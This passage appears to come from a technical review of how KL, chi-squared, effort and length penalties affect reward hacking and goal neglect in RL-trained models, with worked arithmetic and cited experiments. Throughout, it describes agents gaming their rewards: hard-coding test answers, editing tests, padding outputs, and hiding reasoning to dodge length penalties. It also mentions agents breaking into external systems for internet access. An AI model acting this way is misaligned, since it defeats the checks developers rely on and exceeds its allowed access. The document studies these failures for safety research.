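The usual penalty in RLHF uses KL divergence instead of χ² divergence, and it compares the probabilities of actions in each state instead of the states that each policy visits. If a policy makes an outcome 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, each unit of probability on that outcome adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the KL divergence but about 1,000 to the χ² divergence. The χ² penalty is therefore much larger for behaviour that the reference policy hardly ever shows.

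In long tasks, comparing policies by their actions can give a different result from comparing them by the states they reach. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, an agent gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patients' health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in every action, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a lower limit on the true reward. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they differ for a coding agent because each edit changes the files it works on next.

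Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in this task, in the traffic, pandemic and chatbot tasks, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. To estimate the divergence between visited states, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better:

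| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, visited states and actions | χ², visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as for actions | same as for actions |
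| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. But the penalties on actions left the pandemic and glucose agents no better than the reference policy, whereas the penalties on visited states and actions improved on it in all four tasks where the researchers tried them. The choice between KL and χ² mattered less. When applied to visited states and actions, χ² did better in all four tasks, but the margin was wide only in the tomato task. When applied to actions, neither was consistently better, and in the chatbot task the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs. Penalties on visited states alone were less dependable, and the χ² version barely improved on the reference policy in the traffic task.

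These results use the best weight for each penalty, which the researchers could identify because they could measure the true reward in their simulators. A developer who can't measure the true reward might choose a much worse weight.

### Errors with heavy tails

The strongest theoretical case against the penalty concerns proxies that occasionally give an answer an enormous, undeserved score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

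Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t² for every t above 1. The average reward is 2. Rewards above 10,000 occur once in 100 million answers and average 20,000. If the agent instead produces such answers once in 1,000 attempts, its average reward rises by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.01 nats.

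The agent can make the same gain with a smaller divergence by producing higher rewards less often. Rewards above 1,000,000 average 2 million, so producing them once in 100,000 attempts also adds 20 to the average, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. No value of β deters such an agent, because it can always get the same gain with a smaller penalty by producing a more extreme answer less often. By contrast, if rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.14, and a gain of 20 requires 200 nats.

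The agent in this example still gives ordinary answers 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true reward stays close to the reference policy's unless the extreme answers are disastrous. The likely failure is a huge proxy reward with no real improvement.

A χ² penalty works better than a KL penalty. In the example, the χ² divergence is about 100 at both thresholds, so aiming for the higher one doesn't reduce the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues' proof also implies that the proxy reward can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations. A large gain therefore requires a large χ² divergence whenever the standard deviation is finite, even if the tail is heavy.

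The result is reversed when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty then raises the true reward without limit. They find a similar contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors when an agent samples from the reference policy and keeps only answers above a very high score, as a quantilizer with a very small q does. The independence assumption is doubtful, and they say that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, an answer that hard-codes the expected outputs has a high error because its true value is low.

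Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score another 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

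Current reward models therefore probably don't have this problem, although two models are a small sample and light-tailed rewards are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Rewards with an upper limit, such as the pass-or-fail tests that coding agents usually face, can't have it. For the problem to arise, training would also have to find the extreme answers. In the example, the ones that add less divergence occur once in a trillion attempts under the reference policy, and the proof by Shang and colleagues suggests that training may never reinforce answers that rare. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a fixed β would more often increase both the reward and the divergence. They worry more about developers holding the divergence fixed, because an agent can then gain most by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers fall.

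### Reference policies that imitate people

Every guarantee so far compares the agent with its reference policy. Developers would like that policy to be a trusted person's behavior, but in practice they use a language model trained to predict what people write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that using such a model instead makes the KL penalty unreliable for an advanced agent.

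Suppose a trusted engineer would never alter a simulator to make code pass. If the engineer were the reference policy, an agent that altered the simulator would face an infinite KL penalty. A model that predicts the engineer's actions can't be certain of this, especially in situations unlike any in its training data. If that model is the reference policy and gives the act a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty falls to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, however harmful the act is.

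Cohen and colleagues prove their result for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which always assigns some probability to simple patterns of behaviour it hasn't ruled out. An agent can therefore steer into unfamiliar situations and follow a simple, high-reward routine there while incurring a modest KL penalty. They acknowledge that the systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in precisely this way, but take an experiment on a language model as evidence that the problem may be relevant in practice. They propose using a more cautious imitator, which withholds probability from anything the person it imitates might not do.

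### Inherited hacks

The reference policy may already hack the reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded answers, so if an honest repair and a hard-coded one both pass the tests, the penalty can't shift the odds towards the honest one.

Suppose that the reference policy passes the tests in 20% of its attempts, with honest repairs in 18% and hard-coded answers in 2%. One passing answer in ten is a hack, and this stays true at the optimum for every value of β. As β approaches 0, the agent passes almost every time, with honest repairs in 90% of attempts and hard-coded answers in 10%. Its true reward and its rate of hacking are both five times as high as the reference policy's. A stronger penalty would reduce hacks, but it would also reduce honest repairs by the same factor.

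*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter that removes answers the verifier rejects and leaves the relative proportions of the accepted ones unchanged. The paper's experiments test whether real training behaves this way. It may not, because real training proceeds in small steps and adjusts parameters that affect the model's answers to every prompt.

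### When training amplifies a hack

The researchers trained a very small language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of each one exactly. For every problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. In some versions each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many or all of the problems shared one, so the verifier made the same number of errors in every version.

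Before this training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced the share to 2.5%, and the model got 97% of answers right. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16% on average, and accuracy reached only 84%. That average is unreliable, because the ten runs ended anywhere between 2% and 56%. But with triple the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, gave a similar result.

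Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared parameters. Rewarding the answer 37 on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others too. If the verifier rejects 37 on those problems, training lowers its probability again. Training on the other 63 problems therefore counteracts a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on only one problem, but not one that it accepts on all of them. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

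The outcome depends on the number of problems and also on how often the model already gives that answer, which affects the strength of each push. In another test, the starting model gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and training suppressed that answer even when it was accepted on half of them.

A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the filter result, which can do harm. In the version with a separate wrong answer for each problem, a penalty of β = 0.3 left the share of wrong answers at its starting value and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The inherited wrong answers alone would have limited accuracy to about 87%, so the penalty must also have preserved some answers that the verifier rejected. By the same reasoning, a penalty should help when training would otherwise amplify a hack that works on every problem.

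Fixing the verifier can be more effective, if the developer fixes the right errors. Li and colleagues compared removing one wrong answer that the verifier accepted for every problem with removing an equal number of wrong answers specific to individual problems. Accuracy was higher when they removed the shared answer, by 8 percentage points at the standard learning rate and 38 points at the larger rate.

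The model is tiny and the researchers planted the errors, so these figures may not apply to coding agents. But the mechanism fits the training experiments with Qwen models, in which a loophole that worked on every programming problem spread quickly, while a set of 26 different exploits spread slowly.

### Replacing or refining the penalty

Several recent methods try to prevent hacking without holding the whole policy near its starting point. *Gradient regularisation* penalises steepness in place of distance. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reason that similar answers should have similar true rewards. If a tiny change in an answer greatly changes its proxy reward, the proxy is probably wrong about one of the two. They therefore maximise

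J_proxy − γ‖∇J_proxy‖²,

where ∇J_proxy is the gradient of the proxy reward with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards broad plateaus and away from narrow peaks. In a test on general instructions, another language model judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. The largest model won 44% of comparisons after training without a penalty, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with gradient regularisation.

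The same researchers tested *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but regularly replace the reference policy with the current policy. On a summarisation task, this raised one small model's success rate from 62% to 78%, but the best of the four models tested gained nothing. In theory, i rounds of resets lead to the same optimum as a single penalty with weight β/i. A weaker penalty without resets did not match the results, so the benefit must come from the path training takes. Resets are also risky, given the filter result, because if the agent has already begun to hack, the next reference policy includes the hack and the penalty no longer discourages it.

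A *gated penalty* applies only where the proxy seems unreliable. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed one for image generators. When they rewarded a generator for legible text, ordinary training produced readable words in noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Their method ranks each batch of images by the proxy and by two other reward models, then applies the KL penalty to images that rank much higher on the proxy than on the others. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent hacking in their tests. The method depends on the reward models making different mistakes, because it would not penalise an image that all three overrate.

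In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each answer into a short internal code that keeps what predicts people's preferences and discards the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers had codes far from those of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, while normal answers did not. They therefore penalise an answer according to how far its code is from the usual range. The model can then change its wording freely, which a KL penalty on each token would discourage. The share of answers with outlying codes is also a warning sign of hacking during training. A hack that resembles a good answer in every respect the code records would escape both the penalty and the warning.

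All these methods assume that hacks differ from honest work in some way, such as being steep, disputed or unusual. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because no method that uses only the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Their proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, which accepts answers A and B. In one world A is correct and B is a hack, and in the other it is the reverse. Training produces identical records in both, so any adjustment that reduces hacks in one world reduces correct answers in the other. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this result because it depends on the correlation r, which is information about the true reward.

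The assumptions can fail in practice too. In a simple simulated task, Moya and colleagues found that gradient regularisation let the probability of hacking increase. Ackermann and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because a proxy can be wrong across a broad plateau as well as at a narrow peak.

Moya and colleagues recommend checking some accepted answers for correctness. Their correction makes known hacks less likely and is designed not to slow the overall rise in accepted answers. They tested it on a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompt included a wrong answer whose last two digits were right. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and checks on a quarter of the accepted answers, the share of correct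 answers rose to 95.2%. The task had a single known loophole and the checks were always accurate, so checking real code would probably help less.

### When the penalty helps

A KL penalty separates hacks from honest work only by how rare they are under the reference policy. Suppose that honest work is N times as common as a hack under that policy, and that the hack earns Δ more proxy reward. At the optimum, the agent prefers honest work as long as

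β > Δ / ln N.

For Δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.043 if N is 10, 0.014 if N is 1,000 and 0.007 if N is a million. So even when a hack is far rarer in the reference policy, the penalty can be only moderately weaker. If the hack is more common than honest work in the reference policy, no penalty is strong enough.

The penalty also has to prevent more harm than it causes, which depends on how easily the agent can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, using either a fixed rule or another language model to judge the answers. The percentages show how many test problems each model solved:

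| Judge and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion parameters | 73% | 72% | 76% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion parameters | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion parameters | 2% | 56% | 68% |

With the language model as judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 2% without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty prevented this. With the fixed rule, the penalty didn't help, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty when their rewards seemed hard to exploit, and these results support that decision if they were right about the rewards.

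A KL penalty is most promising for a coding agent if the reference policy seldom hacks, the reward has an upper limit, and the tests give little or no extra reward for a hack. In long tasks, the penalty should ideally cover the states the agent reaches as well as its individual actions. The developer also needs some reliable checks of the agent's work at several values of β, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall.

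## Whether costs on effort and control reduce either failure

A KL penalty discourages an agent from departing from its default behaviour, and people seem to face a similar penalty for overriding habits. Doing so feels like work, and people will postpone a goal or give up some reward to avoid tasks that require it. This could explain goal neglect, since a person may understand a rule and still ignore it if following it isn't worth the effort. If so, a penalty that restrains reward hacking could also make an agent neglect its goals.

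### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, propose that people weigh the benefit of overriding a habit against its cost. One of their examples is the Stroop task, where naming a word's colour means overriding the habit of reading it. Doing this takes a *control signal*, which has an identity (respond to the colour) and an intensity (how strongly to favour the colour over the word). The expected value of control, or EVC, is

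EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal).

The sum covers the possible outcomes, such as a correct answer or an error. The value of an outcome is its immediate reward plus the discounted EVC of the best signal available afterwards, so later rewards can make control worthwhile. The cost rises with the signal's intensity. According to the theory, people choose the signal with the highest EVC, so they exert extra control only when the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost.

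Suppose a person names the colour correctly 70% of the time with weak control, which costs 0.05, and 95% of the time with strong control, which costs 0.15. After subtracting these costs, strong control has the higher expected value if a correct answer is worth 1 (0.80 against 0.65), but weak control has the higher value if a correct answer is worth only 0.2 (0.09 against 0.04). Strong control is better only when a correct answer is worth more than 0.4. If a coin toss decided half the rewards regardless of the answer, extra accuracy would affect the reward half as often, so the threshold would double to 0.8.

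Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, varied reward and efficacy separately. Before each Stroop trial, a cue told participants whether they could win $0.10 or $1.00, and whether winning depended on a fast and correct answer or on a weighted coin flip. The researchers set the coin's odds so that participants could expect to win the same amount under both rules, but effort helped only when winning depended on performance.

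In the first study, with 21 people, correct answers came about 10 milliseconds faster for the larger reward and 15 milliseconds faster when performance counted. In the second, with 44 people, the differences were 5 and 6 milliseconds. Accuracy didn't fall, so people weren't simply rushing. The theory also predicts that a larger reward will have more effect when effort is useful. Both studies found a difference in this direction, but it was statistically significant only in the second. It was also significant in a third study of 35 people, which used four levels of each factor.

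These experiments support the idea that people weigh costs and benefits, but they are only indirect evidence about neglect. Answers in the second study took about 650 milliseconds, the incentives changed that time by less than 1%, and the researchers did not test whether people abandoned a rule. Avoiding effort also doesn't easily explain why Duncan's participants neglected more rules after learning extra ones that never applied, since the work was the same. It may better explain why people give up on hard tasks. Frömer and colleagues note that people try harder as a task gets harder, but start to disengage once effort no longer seems to help.

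Shenhav and colleagues also propose that one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, estimates the EVC. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers still disagree about what this region does. The theory's account of costs and benefits could be right even if another region does the calculation.

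People also have to learn when control is worthwhile. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues, 2018) models this as reinforcement learning, where the reward for using a control signal is the utility of the outcome minus the cost of control. A person learns which features of a situation predict that control will be worthwhile, and applies this to similar situations. The model explained the results of five experiments better than two simpler learning models did. Lieder and colleagues expect this kind of learning to cause failures of self-control in some circumstances. Someone who has found that a rule rarely matters might stop following it, even where it now matters. A coding agent could similarly learn that changelog entries are never worth writing, although Lieder and colleagues studied only people.

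### A control cost that simplifies planning

Shenhav and colleagues assume only that the cost of control rises with its intensity. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, give the cost an exact form. In each state s, their agent receives

r(s) − β KL(π‖π₀),

which is the reward minus a KL penalty. (They write λ for β and call π₀ the default policy.)

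They don't justify the penalty by claiming that control uses up energy. They argue instead that it makes planning easier. In a maze, the best turn now depends on the best turn at the next junction, which depends on the one after that, so finding the best route normally means searching through a growing tree of choices. The penalty simplifies the calculation in three steps:

1. The best achievable value of a choice under a KL penalty is β ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(value/β) over the options, weighted by their default probabilities.
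2. The value of a state is therefore v(s) = r(s) + β ln Σ π₀(s′|s) exp(v(s′)/β), where the sum covers the states s′ that the agent can reach next.
3. Write z(s) for exp(v(s)/β). Step 2 then becomes z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) × Σ π₀(s′|s) z(s′).

Each z is now a weighted sum of other z's, so the agent can find them all by solving linear equations. Most of the computation depends on the default policy and the layout of the task, and the agent can reuse it when the goal moves. In Piray and Daw's simulations, the method found the shortest path between every two points in a 10-by-10 maze and came close to the best possible result in a seven-level decision tree. It requires a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, and it is only approximate if actions have uncertain results. In one such task they built, it chose the wrong action.

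The same penalty can produce habits. In another simulation, the agent moved through four rooms to reach a goal, and its default policy gradually shifted towards its usual route. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers moved the goal. The agent then did better than one without a learned default if the new goal was in the same room, but worse if it was in a different room. In the second case, it tended to enter the old room even though its rewards now specified the new goal.

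Piray and Daw compare the model with experiments on people and rats. In the Stroop task, the model's default favours reading the word, and offering money for correct answers reduces errors in both people and the model. In the other experiment, rats learned that a signal predicted a particular food and, separately, that a certain response produced it. The signal then made them favour that response even when they were full. Piray and Daw explain this by modelling the signal as a change to the default. Once the food has no value, nothing offsets the default, so the policy equals it. These comparisons support a control cost of this form, but not the planning method, since Piray and Daw acknowledge that other learning algorithms with the same penalty would show the same biases.

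### How a control cost leads to neglect

An agent with this cost can neglect a requirement while behaving optimally under its objective. Suppose that a coding agent adds a changelog entry after 20% of its repairs by default, and that β is 0.1. The default odds of adding one are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A reward Δ for the entry multiplies these odds by exp(Δ/β):

| Reward for the entry | Odds of adding it | Probability |
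|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 × e¹⁰ ≈ 5,507 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 × e ≈ 0.68 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |

With a reward of 0.1, the agent leaves out most of the entries, although it can write them and could say that the task includes them. The developer would have to offer a reward of about 0.43 to get the agent to write 95% of the entries.

The KL penalty prevents a small reward from correcting the agent's habit of leaving out the entry. It doesn't create the habit, because the agent is never less likely to write the entry than it was by default. An agent that maximised the reward without a penalty would always write the entry for any reward above 0. If the entry earns nothing, however, weakening the penalty doesn't help.

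The same inertia can protect a good habit. Suppose that the agent leaves the tests alone 95% of the time by default, and that editing them gains 0.1 in proxy reward. At β = 0.1, the agent still leaves them alone 87% of the time, but at β = 0.02 the figure falls to 11%. The next table compares this with the changelog entry at a reward of 0.1:

| β | Adds the changelog entry (20% by default) | Leaves the tests alone (95% by default) |
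|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 72% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 11% |

No value of β works well for both goal neglect and reward hacking. Adding the entry and editing the tests earn the same reward, so a penalty weak enough to let the agent correct its neglect also lets it hack.

The developer can avoid this trade-off by changing what the reference policy does by default. If the reference policy adds the entry 90% of the time, the trained agent adds it 96% of the time at β = 0.1, and still 90% if the entry earns no reward. The penalty then protects the changelog as well as the tests. Similarly, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes human control as a way to achieve outcomes that habits would not, which implies that a person with good habits needs less of it. Reminders may help agents for the same reason, if they make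 the reference policy more likely to meet the requirement.

### Adding a price for effort

An effort cost charges for the work that a KL penalty ignores. Take the coding agent that can fix a bug, rig the tests or hand in a partial fix. Keep β at 0.2, and add a price of 0.05 for each unit of computation. Suppose that the real fix takes 4 units and the partial fix takes none. After the charge, their proxy rewards are 0.7 and 0.2. If rigging takes 1 unit, its proxy reward is 0.95, and the agent weights the options as follows:

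- Fix: 0.30 × e^3.5 = 9.93
- Rig: 0.05 × e^4.75 = 5.78
- Partial fix: 0.65 × e^1 = 1.77

The agent now fixes the bug 57% of the time and rigs the tests 33% of the time, and the expected true reward falls from 0.75 to 0.58. If rigging takes 8 units instead, its weight drops to 1.00 and the expected true reward rises to 0.80. The table adds some other cases:

| Price per unit | Units needed to rig | Fix | Rig | Partial fix | Expected true reward |
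|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 75% | 21% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 69% | 19% | 12% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 78% | 8% | 14% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 66% | 2% | 32% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 22% | 0.1% | 78% | 0.30 |

The penalty favours whichever option uses fewer units. If one option takes n more units than another, a penalty of k per unit multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(−kn/β). Here, each extra unit lowers those odds by 22%.

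A penalty on effort may favor doing very little. When rigging takes as much effort as the real fix, the penalty doesn't change their relative odds, but the true reward still falls to 0.70 because the partial fix incurs no penalty. In this example, a penalty of 0.05 per unit of effort improves the true reward only if rigging takes nearly 6 units or more. When rigging takes 8 units, a penalty of 0.2 almost eliminates it, but the agent then hands in a partial fix 78% of the time, and its expected true reward is 0.30, lower than the reference policy's 0.37.

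An effort cost can therefore make neglect worse than the default, which a KL penalty alone can't do in these examples. Suppose again that the agent adds a changelog entry 20% of the time by default and gets no reward for it. If writing the entry takes one unit of effort, at a cost of 0.05 per unit, the rate falls to 13% at β = 0.1 and to 2% at β = 0.02. Weakening the KL penalty makes the neglect worse here because the effort cost then has more influence.

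The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems used a lot of computation to get internet access, so a penalty on computation would have made that hack less attractive. It might also have encouraged the agents to give up on the problem, which would have been a better outcome. But a penalty would favour hacks that need little computation, such as hard-coding three test answers.

### When the hack is longer than the honest answer

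Experiments with penalties for long outputs provide a partial test of the rule that a price favours the cheaper route.

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to list the emotions of people in video clips. The reward compared the list with human labels and ignored synonyms, so extra words cost nothing and improved the chance of a match. The model learned to pad its answers with emotion words. To stop this, the researchers multiplied the reward by a factor that fell below 1 when the model's list had more words than the human one. They tried three versions, where n is the number of words in the model's list and m the number in the human list:

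| Penalty | Factor when n is above m | Factor for 6 words against 3 | Score on test clips | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | yes |
| Lenient | log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 | no |
| Medium | m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 | no |
| Strict | 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | no |

All three penalties stopped the padding. This fits the rule, because the padded answer is longer than an honest one. The scores fell slightly. Part of that fall may be the loss of undeserved points, since the scores come from the same kind of metric that the padding exploited. Lian and colleagues advise against the strict penalty, which led to what they call reward degradation. They report only whether the answers were overlong, not how much padding remained at each penalty strength.

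Length can also be a problem when another model supplies the reward. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a model whose answers to general questions kept getting longer during training. The training method penalised long answers, as well as responses that grew longer without a matching increase in reasoning. It therefore discouraged wordy answers while encouraging reasoning, which avoids some of the risk of penalising all computation.

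### Dodging the penalty

A length penalty is part of the proxy reward, and a model can hack it. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) wanted small reasoning models to use fewer tokens so that the models could run on phones. When they penalised only the tokens in the reasoning section, the model learned to close that section early and continue its lengthy reasoning in the answer. They don't report how often this happened, but they say training quickly collapsed into this strategy.

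The fix was to charge for the whole output. The prompt gives the model a budget of B tokens, and the reward is

R = accuracy × budget factor.

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The budget factor is 1 for outputs shorter than (1 − m)B, then falls linearly to 0 at (1 + m)B, where m sets the width of the margin. With a budget of 3,000 tokens and a margin of 20%, for example, a correct answer earns the full reward up to 2,400 tokens, half at 3,000 and nothing beyond 3,600. Bondarenko and colleagues report that this stopped the model from evading the length penalty. They also found that the KL penalty's weight affected how well the model shortened its reasoning, so developers may need to tune the two penalties together.

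Multiplying the two terms also discourages the model from giving up. Suppose a model can solve a hard problem 20% of the time by writing 10,000 tokens, and the penalty for this length is 0.3. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward, an attempt earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, so the model does better by immediately giving a wrong answer. If the developer applies the penalty only to correct answers, an attempt earns 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 on average, which is more than the zero reward for giving up.

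Penalising length only in correct answers doesn't remove every problem. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) examines a reward of this kind and argues that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several remedies. Some developers penalise long answers more leniently, since hard questions may need them, and others adjust the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. Light-R1's developers limit the reward for shortening correct answers, to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

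### Shorter reasoning and explicit instructions

Models can sometimes write much less without following fewer instructions. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, trained three Qwen3.5 models on mathematics problems with a penalty that adapts to each problem. The model attempts a problem ten times, and the median length of its correct attempts becomes the budget b. An attempt of n tokens earns

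min(1, cos(πn/2b) + 0.8)

if it is correct and shorter than b, and nothing otherwise. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, so they get larger budgets. As the model's solutions become shorter, the budgets shrink too.

The researchers then tested the models on mathematics, science, code and IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions. The table shows the changes from the original models:

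| Model size (parameters) | Tokens, all tests | Average accuracy | Tokens, IFEval | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | −46% | −0.02 points | −41% | +0.23 points |
| 35 billion | −42% | −0.68 points | −61% | +1.30 points |
| 122 billion | −19% | −0.10 points | −16% | −0.05 points |

The 35-billion-parameter model used 61% fewer tokens on IFEval and still followed slightly more instructions. An older method, which repeatedly tightens a limit on length, cut the model's token use on this test by 77% without lowering its score. But it also reduced the model's accuracy by 13 and 22 points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Long reasoning may matter less for following short instructions than for solving hard problems.

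These results are reassuring about instructions in a single prompt, but they don't test the main cause of neglect in the changelog example. Zheng and colleagues applied the penalty only to mathematics problems, where checking the answer covers what the designer wants. They didn't train a model on tasks where it could shorten its output by skipping requirements that earned no reward. They also say their work on agents that use tools was only preliminary.

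The amount of training also matters. The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one mathematics test was almost unchanged after 16 training steps but fell sharply after step 20, as the model cut essential reasoning. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by stopping early, which was possible because they could check the answers.

Applying the penalty only to correct answers protects only the work that the correctness check covers. If an honest repair and a hard-coded one both pass the tests, the shorter one gets a higher reward. Leaving out the changelog entry also gets a higher reward if no test covers it. The developer can reduce both problems by checking the changelog and adding tests that catch hard-coding, but most of the improvement then comes from the better checks. A penalty can also damage qualities that the check misses. Lamparth and colleagues found that a per-token penalty made a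 model overconfident.

None of these experiments measures how often a model hacks its reward or drops requirements as the penalty on effort increases. Lian and colleagues come closest, but they recorded padding only as present or absent. Zheng and colleagues compared three penalty settings and found average accuracies from 79.8% to 82.8%, but they didn't count reward hacks or dropped requirements.

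Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one coding agent with several different penalties on effort, on tasks that contain a shortcut and an untested requirement. The shortcut would be shorter than an honest solution in some tasks and longer in others. The researchers would count hacks and omissions of the untested requirement, and ask a copy of each agent what the task required. If the arithmetic above is right, a larger penalty should reduce hacking only where the shortcut is longer, and increase omissions in both sets of tasks.

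### Why a limited agent isn't necessarily safe

A cost on effort or control leads an agent to accept less reward than it could get. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) describes a case where optimising less fully can make an agent less safe. The paper starts from a 2016 proof that the ability to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent, because such an agent judges every change by its present goals and so has no reason to adopt worse ones. It then considers an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε.

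The agent can earn at most 1 per step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ, so its expected return from any point onwards is at most 1/(1 − γ). After t steps in which the agent could modify itself, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to ε/γ^(t−1), until it reaches that maximum. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a loss of 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67, the loss reaches 10, the most that the agent could have earned.

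Discounting causes this growth. At the first step, a loss of 1 at step 45 counts as about 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may accept a change that leads to the loss. Each later version of the agent can make the same kind of mistake.

Tětek and colleagues find no such growth when an agent optimises perfectly but is slightly wrong about what people value, how its environment works or how much to discount the future. Such an agent rejects any change that looks worse by its own nearly correct standards. In this example, an agent whose idea of human values is off by ε = 0.01 loses at most 0.2, however long it runs.

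The exponential loss is a worst case, and most imperfect agents may do much better. The model assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and that no human operator can correct it. It also doesn't include a KL penalty, which might discourage self-modification if the reference policy almost never attempts it. An effort cost offers less protection, because changing a goal could take less computation than pursuing it. A developer who uses costs to limit an agent would still need another way to prevent or reverse changes to its goals.

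## Active inference and expected free energy

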